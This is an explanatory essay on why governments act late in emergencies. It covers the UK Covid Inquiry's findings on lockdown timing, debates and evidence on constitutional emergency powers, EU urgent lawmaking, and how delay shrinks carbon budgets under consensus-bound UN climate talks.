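The wording of the claim has also drawn criticism. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact, in an analysis covered by GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the figure, but did not question the conclusion about timing. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that the word was too definitive. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, he maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence rather than on one model.

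An earlier start would have saved between 10,000 and 33,000 lives in the first wave, according to the model. The final toll would not necessarily have fallen by the same number. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that Hallett makes no such claim about the pandemic as a whole, in which 227,000 people died in the UK. With fewer people immune after the first wave, the second might have been larger unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn. Still, delaying infections helped a lot because vaccination began in December 2020, and many people who had avoided the virus until then were much better protected when they were later exposed.

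### Where the time went

The UK government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, 61 days before the lockdown. The government and its advisers spent most of that time detecting the spread of the virus and recognising what it meant.

Detection was slow because the UK could test few people and had no adequate system for tracking infections. Briefly's *UK Covid-19 pandemic surveillance was weeks out of date*, a digest of press coverage, reports that confirmed cases could take up to three weeks to reach the health database. At a doubling time of 3.5 days, a three-week-old count would be too low by a factor of 64, even if it included every case. Scientists also believed at first that infections were doubling every five or six days, so they would have expected about a sixfold increase over two weeks when the true increase was 16-fold.

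The UK government recognised the threat later than even the available evidence warranted, and Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". Graham Medley, a senior modeller on SAGE, told the Inquiry it was clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. But the health department gave misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair any meetings of the government's emergency committee, COBR, that month, and the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term school holiday, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

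The UK government took perhaps ten days to decide to lock down. By 13 March, it knew that there were several times as many cases as it had thought and that hospitals might be overwhelmed under its plan to slow the spread gently, but it still had no plan for a lockdown. Hallett found that none of the UK's four governments had properly examined what closing schools would do to children, or how and when a lockdown would end. After spending weeks on the problem, they hurriedly chose the most drastic measure available.

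A day lost in early February did as much harm as one lost during those last ten days in March, if each delayed the lockdown by a day. The last ten days attract the most criticism because infections were highest then. A government that had tested widely in February could have taken just as long to decide in March and still acted sooner.

Implementation also caused delays. Northern Ireland had trained more than 800 civil servants to run an emergency centre in case the UK left the European Union without a deal. Officials activated the centre on 16 March, but by the next day only one person had volunteered to staff it, and it did not open until 26 March.

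By the autumn, testing and data had improved greatly, and the governments had months of warning about a second wave. On 21 September, SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among measures to consider introducing immediately. England's second national lockdown began 45 days later, on 5 November. Better information had helped the government detect the threat sooner, and this time most of the delay came from deciding what to do. Hallett calls the repeated failure "inexcusable".

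### Four governments, one virus

Health policy is devolved in the UK, so the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast could set different rules. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* compares how they made decisions and how they handled the autumn.

| Government | Who made the main decisions | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, acting for England | The prime minister and small groups of ministers | Weak restrictions, then a lockdown on 5 November |
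| Scotland | The first minister and a small group of ministers | Quick, strict local measures and no nationwide lockdown |
| Wales | The whole Cabinet, mostly by consensus | A two-week "firebreak" lockdown from 23 October |
| Northern Ireland | A politically divided Executive | Four weeks of restrictions from 16 October, then a series of short extensions and gaps |

In London, small groups took over much of the Cabinet's role. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that COBR decided to impose the first lockdown and that the Cabinet discussed it only after the public announcement. Ministers heard about the second lockdown a few hours before it was officially announced, when the press had already reported it. Michael Gove, a senior minister, said speed was part of the reason for leaving the Cabinet out.

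Making decisions in smaller groups instead of Cabinet probably saved little time, since a Cabinet meeting takes a few hours and the delays lasted weeks. It also narrowed the advice. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that working this way lost "the richness of the balancing arguments" from other departments. Four ministerial groups set up in March 2020 were also chaired by the ministers whose departments they were supposed to scrutinise. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired the one on healthcare, which left little chance to check whether his department could deliver ventilators and protective equipment. The government replaced the groups within about three months.

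The Welsh government kept its Cabinet fully involved in decisions but still acted late. It was advised on 5 October that further restrictions were needed and introduced them 18 days later. From August to December, Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations, which Hallett attributes to failed local restrictions and to relaxing the rules too quickly. Seeking consensus may have slowed the Welsh decision, but Wales still acted on SAGE's advice of 21 September 13 days sooner than England, where decision-making was much more concentrated.

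Northern Ireland started its circuit breaker a week before the Welsh firebreak and almost three weeks before England's second lockdown. The parties in its Executive share power by law, and their disputes made the policy incoherent. Advisers had recommended six weeks of restrictions, but ministers agreed to four, extended them by one week, let them lapse for a week, and then reimposed them for two more. Hallett notes that cases rose by 25% during the gap. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) reports that relations between ministers were so poor that they stopped giving joint press conferences for ten weeks after a row about a funeral. A government with many veto players can evidently act sooner than some of its neighbours and still do badly if its members have to renegotiate every extension.

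Scotland's response suggests that a small group can act quickly and effectively, although the first minister's dominance often kept other ministers and advisers out of decisions. The four governments also differed in geography, population and the timing of outbreaks, so comparing them can't show which structure is best. But London and Scotland both concentrated decisions, and only Scotland moved quickly in the autumn, which is evidence against the assumption that leaving people out produces speed. Hallett found that all four governments reacted too late when the more contagious Alpha variant spread that winter.

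### Did democracies respond more slowly?

In early 2020, many commentators contrasted China's swift lockdown of Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, with hesitation in Europe and the United States. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) supports the contrast, finding that among the mostly wealthy members of the OECD, stronger democracies were slower to impose restrictions. It also found that governments tended to copy their neighbours, and that stronger democracies responded more to what other countries did. However, a wider comparison of 152 countries found that level of democracy did not predict how fast a country acted.

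Whether a government acted late depends partly on how far the virus had already spread in its country. New Zealand went into lockdown on 25 March 2020, two days after the UK, but at a much earlier stage of its outbreak. Nobody in New Zealand had yet died of COVID-19, whereas more than 300 people had died in the UK. New Zealand eliminated local transmission within a few months.

China's response also looks slower when measured from the first signs of danger. In early January, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease. On 20 January, Chinese officials publicly confirmed that it was spreading between people, and the lockdown followed three days later. The decision to lock down was extremely fast, but the suppression of warnings had slowed detection and recognition of the outbreak. China was also slow to revise its policy. It kept its strict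 controls until December 2022, then dropped them abruptly when many of its oldest citizens still lacked a booster dose.

Acting early is not enough by itself. Peru imposed a strict national lockdown in mid-March 2020, a week before the UK, and still had one of the highest recorded death rates in the world. Many Peruvians worked informally and had to go out each day to earn money and buy food, and hospitals ran short of oxygen. Peru would score high for speed on an index of restrictions, even though its lockdown was much less effective than the rules alone would suggest.

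Deaths are a better measure of success, but official counts are unreliable. A country will report few COVID-19 deaths if it tests few people or if its government wants to hide its failures. Researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic with the World Mortality Dataset* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) found that excess deaths were more than four times the reported toll in Russia and about a hundred times the reported toll in Tajikistan.

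Under-reporting was often worst in authoritarian countries, so official death counts make their performance look better than it was. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jain, Clarke and Beaney, 2022) used excess deaths instead and found that countries with better-quality democracy tended to have lower mortality. Citizens who trust their government may follow its advice more readily, and a free press makes it harder to conceal an outbreak.

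Other differences between countries could produce the same pattern or hide it. Democracies are richer on average, which gives them better hospitals and earlier access to vaccines. They also have older populations and more international air travel, both of which raised their death tolls early on. Statistical adjustment only partly corrects for these differences, and many of the poorest countries don't register deaths well enough to be included in the comparison. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that democracy was a general handicap in the pandemic, but not to show that democracy itself saved lives.

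### The international alarm

The formal global alarm is a public health emergency of international concern, which the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares after consulting a committee of experts. The committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general did not declare an emergency. He declared one after it met again on 30 January, when officials knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

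The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its member states' request, reported in May 2021. Its co-chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel concluded that the emergency declaration could have come at least a week earlier, but it was much more critical of what happened afterwards. It said that too many governments had chosen to "wait and see", and it called February 2020 a lost month. Hallett later reached the same judgment about the UK.

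The UK locked down 53 days after the WHO's emergency declaration. An earlier declaration, on 22 January, would have made little difference if governments had ignored it in the same way. The WHO can recommend measures once it declares an emergency, but it cannot make countries adopt them. Many governments reacted more strongly on 11 March, when the WHO's director-general described the outbreak as a pandemic, although that word had no legal force at the time.

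In June 2024, member states of the World Health Organization agreed to amend the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs declarations of international health emergencies. The amendments came into force in September 2025 and create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. Because high risk is enough, the director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. The amendments also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations.

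These changes make the alarm clearer and may help ministers who want to act early persuade their colleagues. Each government still chooses its own measures, and the United States has rejected the changes. Governments may also treat the older declaration as the lesser warning and wait for the higher one. If infections are doubling every 3.5 days, they would multiply sixteenfold during a two-week gap between the two alarms.

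## Handing decisions to the executive in an emergency

In 2020, the UK government moved decisions from its Cabinet to a few ministers and still acted late. The idea that fewer people can act faster is much older, and most constitutions now give the executive emergency powers for a limited time when a government declares an emergency. Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, reports that about 70% of countries had such provisions at the end of the Second World War and about 90% by 2000. Constitutions also now list more kinds of events that justify using these powers.

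### The case for concentrating power

The Roman Republic normally shared its highest office between two consuls, and either could block the other. In a war or serious unrest, a consul could name someone else as dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, so the person who decided that Rome needed a dictator did not become one. The dictator could give orders without a colleague's consent but had to step down when the task was finished, and after six months at the latest. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, defeated an enemy army and resigned after about two weeks.

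Niccolò Machiavelli defended the Roman office of dictator in his *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517. He argued that a republic's ordinary procedures are slow because no official can do everything alone and it takes time to reconcile several opinions. A republic with no lawful way to act quickly must therefore either keep its laws and be ruined or break them. He warned that breaking laws for good reasons gets people used to it, which makes it easier for others to break them for bad reasons later.

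Machiavelli thought the dictatorship was safe because of its limits. The dictator served briefly, for one purpose, and could not abolish the Senate or change the constitution. Machiavelli contrasted the dictator with the ten men whom the Romans appointed in 451 BC to write new laws. The Romans suspended the consuls and the tribunes at the same time, so nobody was left to watch the ten, and they became tyrants.

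Roman dictators generally gave up power within their six-month limit for about three centuries, as far as the surviving histories show. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held the title without that limit, but both had armies behind them. Machiavelli concluded that long military commands had destroyed the republic, and that Caesar would have found another title if the dictatorship had not existed.

John Locke's version of emergency power, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), has no time limit. He describes prerogative as the power to act for the public good without a law and sometimes against one. He argues that legislatures are not always in session, are usually too large and slow to act in time, and cannot foresee every accident. For example, someone may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading. The people judge afterwards whether the ruler used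 this power for their good, but Locke admits that they have no court to appeal to if the ruler disagrees. He also warns that good rulers are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors cite the powers people allowed them as a precedent.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the modern case for handing emergency decisions to the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that the executive has more information about a new threat than judges or legislators do, and can act faster and more secretly. Executives make mistakes in an emergency, but so do judges, whose precedents come from calmer times. Judges who try to correct the executive may therefore block good measures as well as bad ones. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergency powers always grow, since American governments relaxed many restrictions after earlier wars.

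In the earlier comparison of two systems of veto players, those who judged proposals on their merits stopped most of the bad ones, while the others only caused delay. Posner and Vermeule in effect treat courts and legislatures as the kind that only causes delay during an emergency. This is most plausible in the first hours or days. After that, judges and legislators know less than the executive partly because it decides what to tell them, and a government could fix that by briefing them.

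### Preparing the procedure and ending it on time

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that people don't have to stop thinking to act quickly. She uses the example of cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Doctors have spent years working out how many chest compressions to give for each breath, and they revise the numbers as evidence comes in. Because this deliberation takes place before the emergency, a trained bystander only has to remember the result and can start within seconds. Scarry treats the requirement that Congress authorise a war as a procedure of the same kind, and she objects to leaving nuclear launches to the president alone.

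Rehearsal works best for emergencies that happen often. A country can't rehearse for a danger that has never occurred, but it can settle in advance who will decide and who will check the decision. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, legislators got past the soldiers around the building and voted 190 to 0 against it in less than three hours. Courts later ruled the declaration an abuse of emergency powers, according to The Recursive. Legislators could act this fast partly because they only had to vote yes or no, whereas writing a pandemic law takes longer.

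The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that the executive should be able to act first, but that each renewal of its emergency powers should need a larger majority than the last. The table compares his proposal with some existing arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul, who names a dictator | Six months |
| France, Article 16 | The president | No fixed end, though the Constitutional Council must review it after 60 days |
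| South Africa | The president | 21 days, then up to three months with a majority vote, then up to three months at a time with 60% |
| Ackerman's proposal | The executive | A week or two, then two months at a time with a majority, 60%, 70% and finally 80% |

After about six months of Ackerman's scheme, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency. Unlike an ordinary supermajority rule, which makes the law hard to change, Ackerman's makes a departure from the law hard to prolong. In the United States, by contrast, Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the vote and so needs the support of only a little over a third of one chamber to continue the emergency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that emergencies lapse within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that approved emergencies need a new vote every year.

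Ackerman designed his scheme with terrorism in mind. He thought an attack might kill huge numbers of people but would not replace the government, so the main constitutional danger was a government that kept too much power for too long. His scheme suits a long catastrophe less well. If a pandemic were still spreading in the eighth month, a fifth of the legislators could remove the government's quarantine powers, or demand unrelated favours in return for keeping them. Repeated short extensions by Northern Ireland's ministers went badly in 2020. The legislature could avoid these problems by spending the first months writing an ordinary law for the long term, which would need only a simple majority.

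The scheme also fails if one party controls nearly every seat. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's government declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022, and the legislature has extended it repeatedly. His party won 54 of the 60 seats in 2024, enough to meet even an 80% threshold.

### Do broader emergency powers save lives?

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, tested whether fewer people die in natural disasters when the constitution gives the executive more power. They chose natural disasters because a government can provoke a political crisis but not an earthquake. Their data cover up to 1,511 country-years, from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in which a disaster affected at least one in a thousand inhabitants. Governments declared an emergency in 23% of these country-years.

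Bjørnskov and Voigt scored six features of each constitution from 0 to 1, with higher scores for rules that favour the executive. They averaged the three features that concern how easily the executive can declare an emergency into one index, and the three that concern the powers it gains by doing so into another. They then compared the number of deaths from disasters, controlling for how many people the disasters affected, the country's population and income, its form of government, deaths in the previous year and several other factors.

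Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died where the constitution granted more emergency powers. Their index of those powers has an estimated coefficient of 0.807, with the logarithm of deaths as the outcome. An increase of one standard deviation in the index (0.183) is therefore associated with about 16% more deaths (exp(0.807 × 0.183) ≈ 1.16), with a 95% range of about 4% to 29%. When Bjørnskov and Voigt left out OECD members, the coefficient rose to 1.024.

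They also tested the six features separately. The percentages below, converted from their coefficients, compare a score of 1 with a score of 0.

| Feature that favours the executive | Change in deaths | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer limits on who may declare an emergency | −3% | No |
| Less need for others to approve it | −26% | No |
| More grounds that justify it | +50% | Yes |
| Power to dissolve parliament | +25% | No |
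| Power to suspend rights | +68% | Yes |
| Power to seize property and censor the media | +25% | No |

The power to suspend rights accounts for most of the result. The overall index of how easily a government can declare an emergency, the study's closest measure of speed, had no clear effect on deaths. The study therefore provides evidence against broad powers but little evidence against declaring emergencies quickly.

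Bjørnskov and Voigt say in their abstract that presidential democracies save more lives than parliamentary ones, but the evidence for this is thin. Outside the OECD, presidential democracies had about 39% fewer deaths, a result of borderline statistical significance. In the full sample, the difference was only 4% and could easily be due to chance. Even a real advantage wouldn't show that concentrated power was the cause, because presidential systems often have a separately elected legislature that can block the president.

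The abstract also says that basic rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare, but the main results show no clear effect of this kind on either of the study's two rights indices.

### How far the disaster study can be trusted

Countries with broader emergency powers could have more deaths even if the powers did no harm, because these countries may differ from others in ways that also affect deaths. In an earlier paper, *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that constitutions grant more discretion in countries that have recently had a coup, and less in countries prone to natural disasters. A country that has just had a coup may have a weak civil service, and countries that often face disasters may be better at handling them.

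The 2022 study partly addresses this problem. It controls for the previous year's deaths and finds almost no correlation between a constitution's emergency powers and the share of the population that disasters affect. But it doesn't measure the quality of the civil service directly, and income is only a rough substitute. The number of people affected is also an imperfect control, because a government that evacuates a town in time may reduce both that number and deaths.

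The association between powers and deaths looks the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. This result is more puzzling, because if misuse of the powers caused deaths, the association should be stronger in years when governments could use them. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that some governments use declared emergencies well and others abuse them, which would make the average hard to estimate. Another explanation is that broad powers on paper reflect something else about the country.

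They also did not observe how the extra deaths came about. According to the study's abstract, the "most plausible" explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to enhance their power. Rafael Trujillo, for example, used a hurricane in the Dominican Republic to declare martial law and tighten his hold on the country. A government that is focused on arresting opponents might well neglect rescue work. But showing that this happened across 122 countries would require records of what officials did after each disaster, which the study does not have.

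The disasters were also small compared with a global catastrophe. The average logarithm of deaths corresponds to about 23 deaths in a typical disaster year. A government can handle a flood of that size with ordinary powers, so extra powers may add little. They could matter more in a pandemic that doubles twice a week, but the opportunities for abuse would also be greater. The findings may support requiring a government to justify each special power, especially the power to suspend rights, but they don't show that special powers would increase deaths in every catastrophe.

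### Emergencies that break the law or never end

Time limits work only if governments obey them. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 (about 13%) unconstitutional because the government declared the emergency improperly, ignored the rules while it lasted, or continued it past the legal limit. Autocracies violated their constitutions in these ways more often than democracies.

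Bjørnskov and colleagues found that states of emergency were more likely to be unlawful where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Governments may be skipping votes they expect to lose, but more requirements also give a government more chances to break one.

The pandemic reversed the pattern for democracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies in 2020 and 2021, and that countries with better rule of law had a higher risk of them. Democratic leaders may generally follow the law in emergencies but still break it in one that frightens them and their voters. The UK's pandemic inquiry called for more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers, including time limits.

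Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, a democracy with a 4% chance of eroding in a normal year would have a 7% chance in a year under a state of emergency. Some of the difference probably comes from the crises themselves, since a civil conflict can both prompt a state of emergency and damage democracy directly.

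Some states of emergency last because nobody has to justify continuing them. Israel has been under one since 1948, and its parliament renews it regularly. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that renewal there has become routine, even though the courts limit how the government uses its powers. It describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, which set out in detail how an emergency begins but not how it ends. Requiring a vote may not solve this if legislators approve renewals out of habit. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal, as Ackerman proposes, would at least force the government to persuade more legislators each time.

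### Response risk

Response risk is the danger created by a response to a threat. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, apply the idea to research on human extinction. They argue that greater fear makes it easier for a government to justify extreme powers, and that extinction is the greatest fear. They call the habit of using emergencies to reassert authority the "Stomp Reflex".

Cremer and Kemp's main example is nuclear war. The threat of a sudden attack led the United States to give one person the authority to launch its nuclear weapons and to build a large system of official secrecy. This sped up the decision, but it left fewer people able to stop a mistaken launch. Cremer and Kemp argue that these changes made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They also cite Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of natural disasters as evidence that emergency powers make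 crises worse, so on this point their argument has the same weaknesses as that study.

Cremer and Kemp worry about similar proposals for future technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some invention might one day make it easy for a small group to devastate civilisation. He suggests that preventing this could require almost total surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp think aspiring autocrats could use such ideas, and doubt the surveillance would work. But Bostrom's argument applies only if such an invention appears, and the harm from surveillance would then have to be weighed against the deaths it might prevent.

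Whether emergency powers reduce overall risk can depend on how long they last. Suppose a danger lasts three years, and emergency powers lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point in each of those years. For as long as they remain in force, the powers also add 0.2 points a year to the chance of an equally bad tyranny. If they end with the danger, they prevent three points of risk and add 0.6, but if they last more than 15 years, they add more risk than they prevented. A danger that lasts for generations has no obvious end date, which is one reason to be wary of proposals for authoritarian climate policy.

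Cremer and Kemp recommend democratic checks as a fail-safe. They argue that voters are unlikely to accept measures that could kill many of them, and that diverse groups make fewer mistakes in the long run. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies to reduce extinction risk before governments adopt them. Such assemblies would suit decisions that can wait a few months. In a panic, though, an elected body may be as hasty as an executive. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. Several of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006.

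### Legitimacy and compliance

Most emergency measures need the cooperation of people the government cannot watch. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and people's views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair. Tyler asked about everyday laws such as speed limits, and people may behave differently when they are afraid.

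A small difference in compliance can decide whether a measure works. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and anyone who obeys a stay-at-home order infects nobody. If 60% obey, each case leads to 1.2 more on average and the epidemic keeps growing. If 75% obey, each case leads to 0.75 more and the epidemic shrinks. But a government that spent a week persuading people to comply before issuing the order could face four times as many infections by then. It would often do better to issue the order at once, explain it, and ask the legislature to approve or cancel it within days.

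Governments can also claim urgency when the danger is much less immediate. The European Commission proposes nearly all European Union laws, and its "Better Regulation" rules normally require it to assess the effects of a major proposal and consult the public first. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigated three proposals where the Commission had skipped some of these steps. Her November 2025 *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* concluded that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration.

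| Proposal | Why the Commission called it urgent | Shortcut | Progress by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant smuggling, November 2023 | Rising migration and fast-changing smuggling | No impact assessment | Not yet adopted |
| Farm policy, March 2024 | Farmers' protests, some of them violent | No impact assessment or public consultation | Adopted within two months |
| Corporate sustainability, February 2025 | Weak competitiveness and approaching deadlines for companies | No impact assessment; departments had under 24 hours to comment | Parliament had just agreed its negotiating position |

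Only the farm law passed quickly. A standard 12-week public consultation would have delayed it considerably, since it took less time than that to get from proposal to adoption. In the sustainability case, the Commission gave its departments less than a day over a weekend to comment, instead of the 48 hours its fast-track procedure allows. This saved about a day, but the European Parliament then took 260 days to agree its position. The smuggling proposals were still pending after two years. The complainants pointed out that the Parliament had commissioned its own impact assessments to replace the missing ones, so part of the work had moved to a later stage.

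The Ombudsman's main objection was that the rules did not define urgency, so the Commission's political leaders could call almost anything urgent. In the sustainability case, the Commission recorded its decision to skip the impact assessment in an email that gave no reason. In the other two cases, it could produce no written decision. It published its evidence for the farm law seven months after the law had passed. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly, but said that some principles of lawmaking "cannot be compromised even for the sake of urgency", according to her office's press release. She did not judge whether the laws themselves were good.

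The Commission replied that its rules are not legally binding and allow exceptions for political urgency. It maintained that all three proposals had been urgent for objective reasons, and noted that the Parliament and member governments had passed the farm law without substantial changes. In February 2026, it agreed to record and explain future exceptions and to consider clearer criteria. The criteria it published in April include legal deadlines and the likely consequences of not acting, but also a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

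The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June. Anjinho welcomed the Commission's promises but called the political criterion too vague, and she remained concerned that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. The Commission retained its three-month limit for publishing the evidence behind an urgent proposal. The farm law passed in two months, so evidence published within that limit could still have appeared after the law was adopted.

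GreenDeal-NET's *Speed vs. Legitimacy in EU Policymaking*, an opinion article by three academics, warns that shortcuts lead to "cynicism and resistance". But following the procedure does not guarantee acceptance. The Commission had assessed and consulted on the original farm rules, and farmers still protested until it relaxed them. The article proposes listing the emergencies that justify a faster procedure, such as wars and major natural disasters, and still requiring a simplified impact assessment and a call for evidence of at least ten days in those cases. Ten days would be too long in the first weeks of an epidemic, but would have delayed any of these three proposals only slightly.

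## Climate change: delay that accumulates

In the first weeks of COVID-19, a government that acted a week late faced four times as many infections. A week's delay in cutting greenhouse gas emissions makes no measurable difference to the climate. But much of the carbon dioxide emitted during a delay stays in the air for centuries, so the harm from each year of delay adds to the harm from the years before.

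### The carbon budget

How far the planet warms depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts emissions for 2026 at 43.3 billion tonnes. Postponing cuts worldwide by a year would therefore add roughly 0.02°C of long-lasting warming, and ten such years would add about 0.2°C.

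The remaining carbon budget is the amount people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Suppose it equals B years of emissions at the current rate. If the world carries on at that rate for d years, B − d years' worth is left. If emissions then fall in a straight line to zero over T years, they average half the current rate, so the phase-out uses up T/2 years' worth. Setting T/2 equal to B − d gives

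T = 2(B − d)

Each year of delay shortens the phase-out by two years. With B = 25, a world that starts at once has 50 years and must cut 2% of today's emissions each year. After ten years' delay, it has 30 years and must cut 3.3% a year. After twenty, it has ten years and must cut 10% a year. Delay also brings forward the date by which emissions must reach zero, from 50 years from now with no delay to 40 years from now after a ten-year delay. A coal plant built during the delay might have to close long before it wears out.

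The table applies the formula to the January 2026 budgets in the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025*. Each budget gives a 50% chance of staying within the limit, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026).

| Warming limit | Budget (billion tonnes) | Years of current emissions | Phase-out, no delay | After 5 years' delay | After 10 years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
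| 1.5°C | 170 | 4 | 8 years | Budget gone | Budget gone |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 12 | 24 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 25 | 50 years | 40 years | 30 years |

The Global Carbon Project also calculates that steady cuts reaching net zero in 2050 would fit the 1.7°C limit, which roughly agrees with the 24 years in the table.

By November 2026, its estimate of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C had fallen to 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about three and a half years of current emissions, so emissions falling in a straight line would have to reach zero in about seven years. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) reports that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade, a rate that would take it past 1.5°C around 2030. The UN Environment Programme now considers passing 1.5°C unavoidable. Bringing the temperature back down would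 require removing carbon dioxide from the air, and the Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal technologies offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year.

Scientists also revise the budgets. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, the same as a year earlier, even though the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in the meantime. A reassessment found that human-caused warming was rising less than expected. The budget depends even more on the level of risk considered acceptable, and is only 30 billion tonnes for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C.

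On these numbers, governments have time for careful procedure. If every government spent an extra six months consulting the public before starting its phase-out, the additional warming would be about 0.01°C. The delays that matter last for decades, and critics of the UN climate talks blame much of that lost time on how the talks reach decisions.

### Why UN climate talks need consensus

Almost every country belongs to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty whose members meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, members were supposed to adopt rules of procedure. One version of the draft voting rule, Rule 42, would have let a two-thirds majority decide when members could not reach consensus. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected. Members have applied the draft rules without Rule 42 ever since, which leaves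 consensus as the default. A country that benefits from the consensus default can also block any attempt to change it.

Consensus requires only that no party formally objects, but even that is difficult with 198 parties. If each had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, only about 14% of proposals would pass. In practice, countries negotiate in blocs, and the chair has some discretion. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of objectors prevented the conference from adopting its main agreement, but in Cancún the next year, the Mexican chair declared a deal adopted over Bolivia's objection.

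Countries first agreed to call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels", the main cause of climate change, in Dubai in 2023, 31 years after the climate convention was signed. Some of that delay reflects real disagreement about who should pay, but the need for consensus also let oil exporters keep fossil fuels out of the text.

### Belém and Antalya

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, scores of countries wanted a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai promise. Oil producers led by Saudi Arabia and Russia threatened to collapse the talks if the deal mentioned fossil fuels, according to Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans*. The United States sent no delegation, for the first time since 1992. C2ES (2026), an American climate policy organisation, describes nearly 24 hours of continuous closed-door talks before the parties adopted a package. The package did not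 include the roadmap, but Brazil promised to prepare one on fossil fuels and another on deforestation. Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belém* reports that the supporters accepted this compromise outside the formal process.

COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ran two days late in November 2026 and became the longest COP in history. It was the first since 2009 to end without an overarching agreement. The final draft referred to the Dubai decision but did not name fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft. People's Daily Online's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Murat Kurum, then told the closing session, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text". The parties still adopted some narrower decisions, including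 one on support for countries hit by climate disasters.

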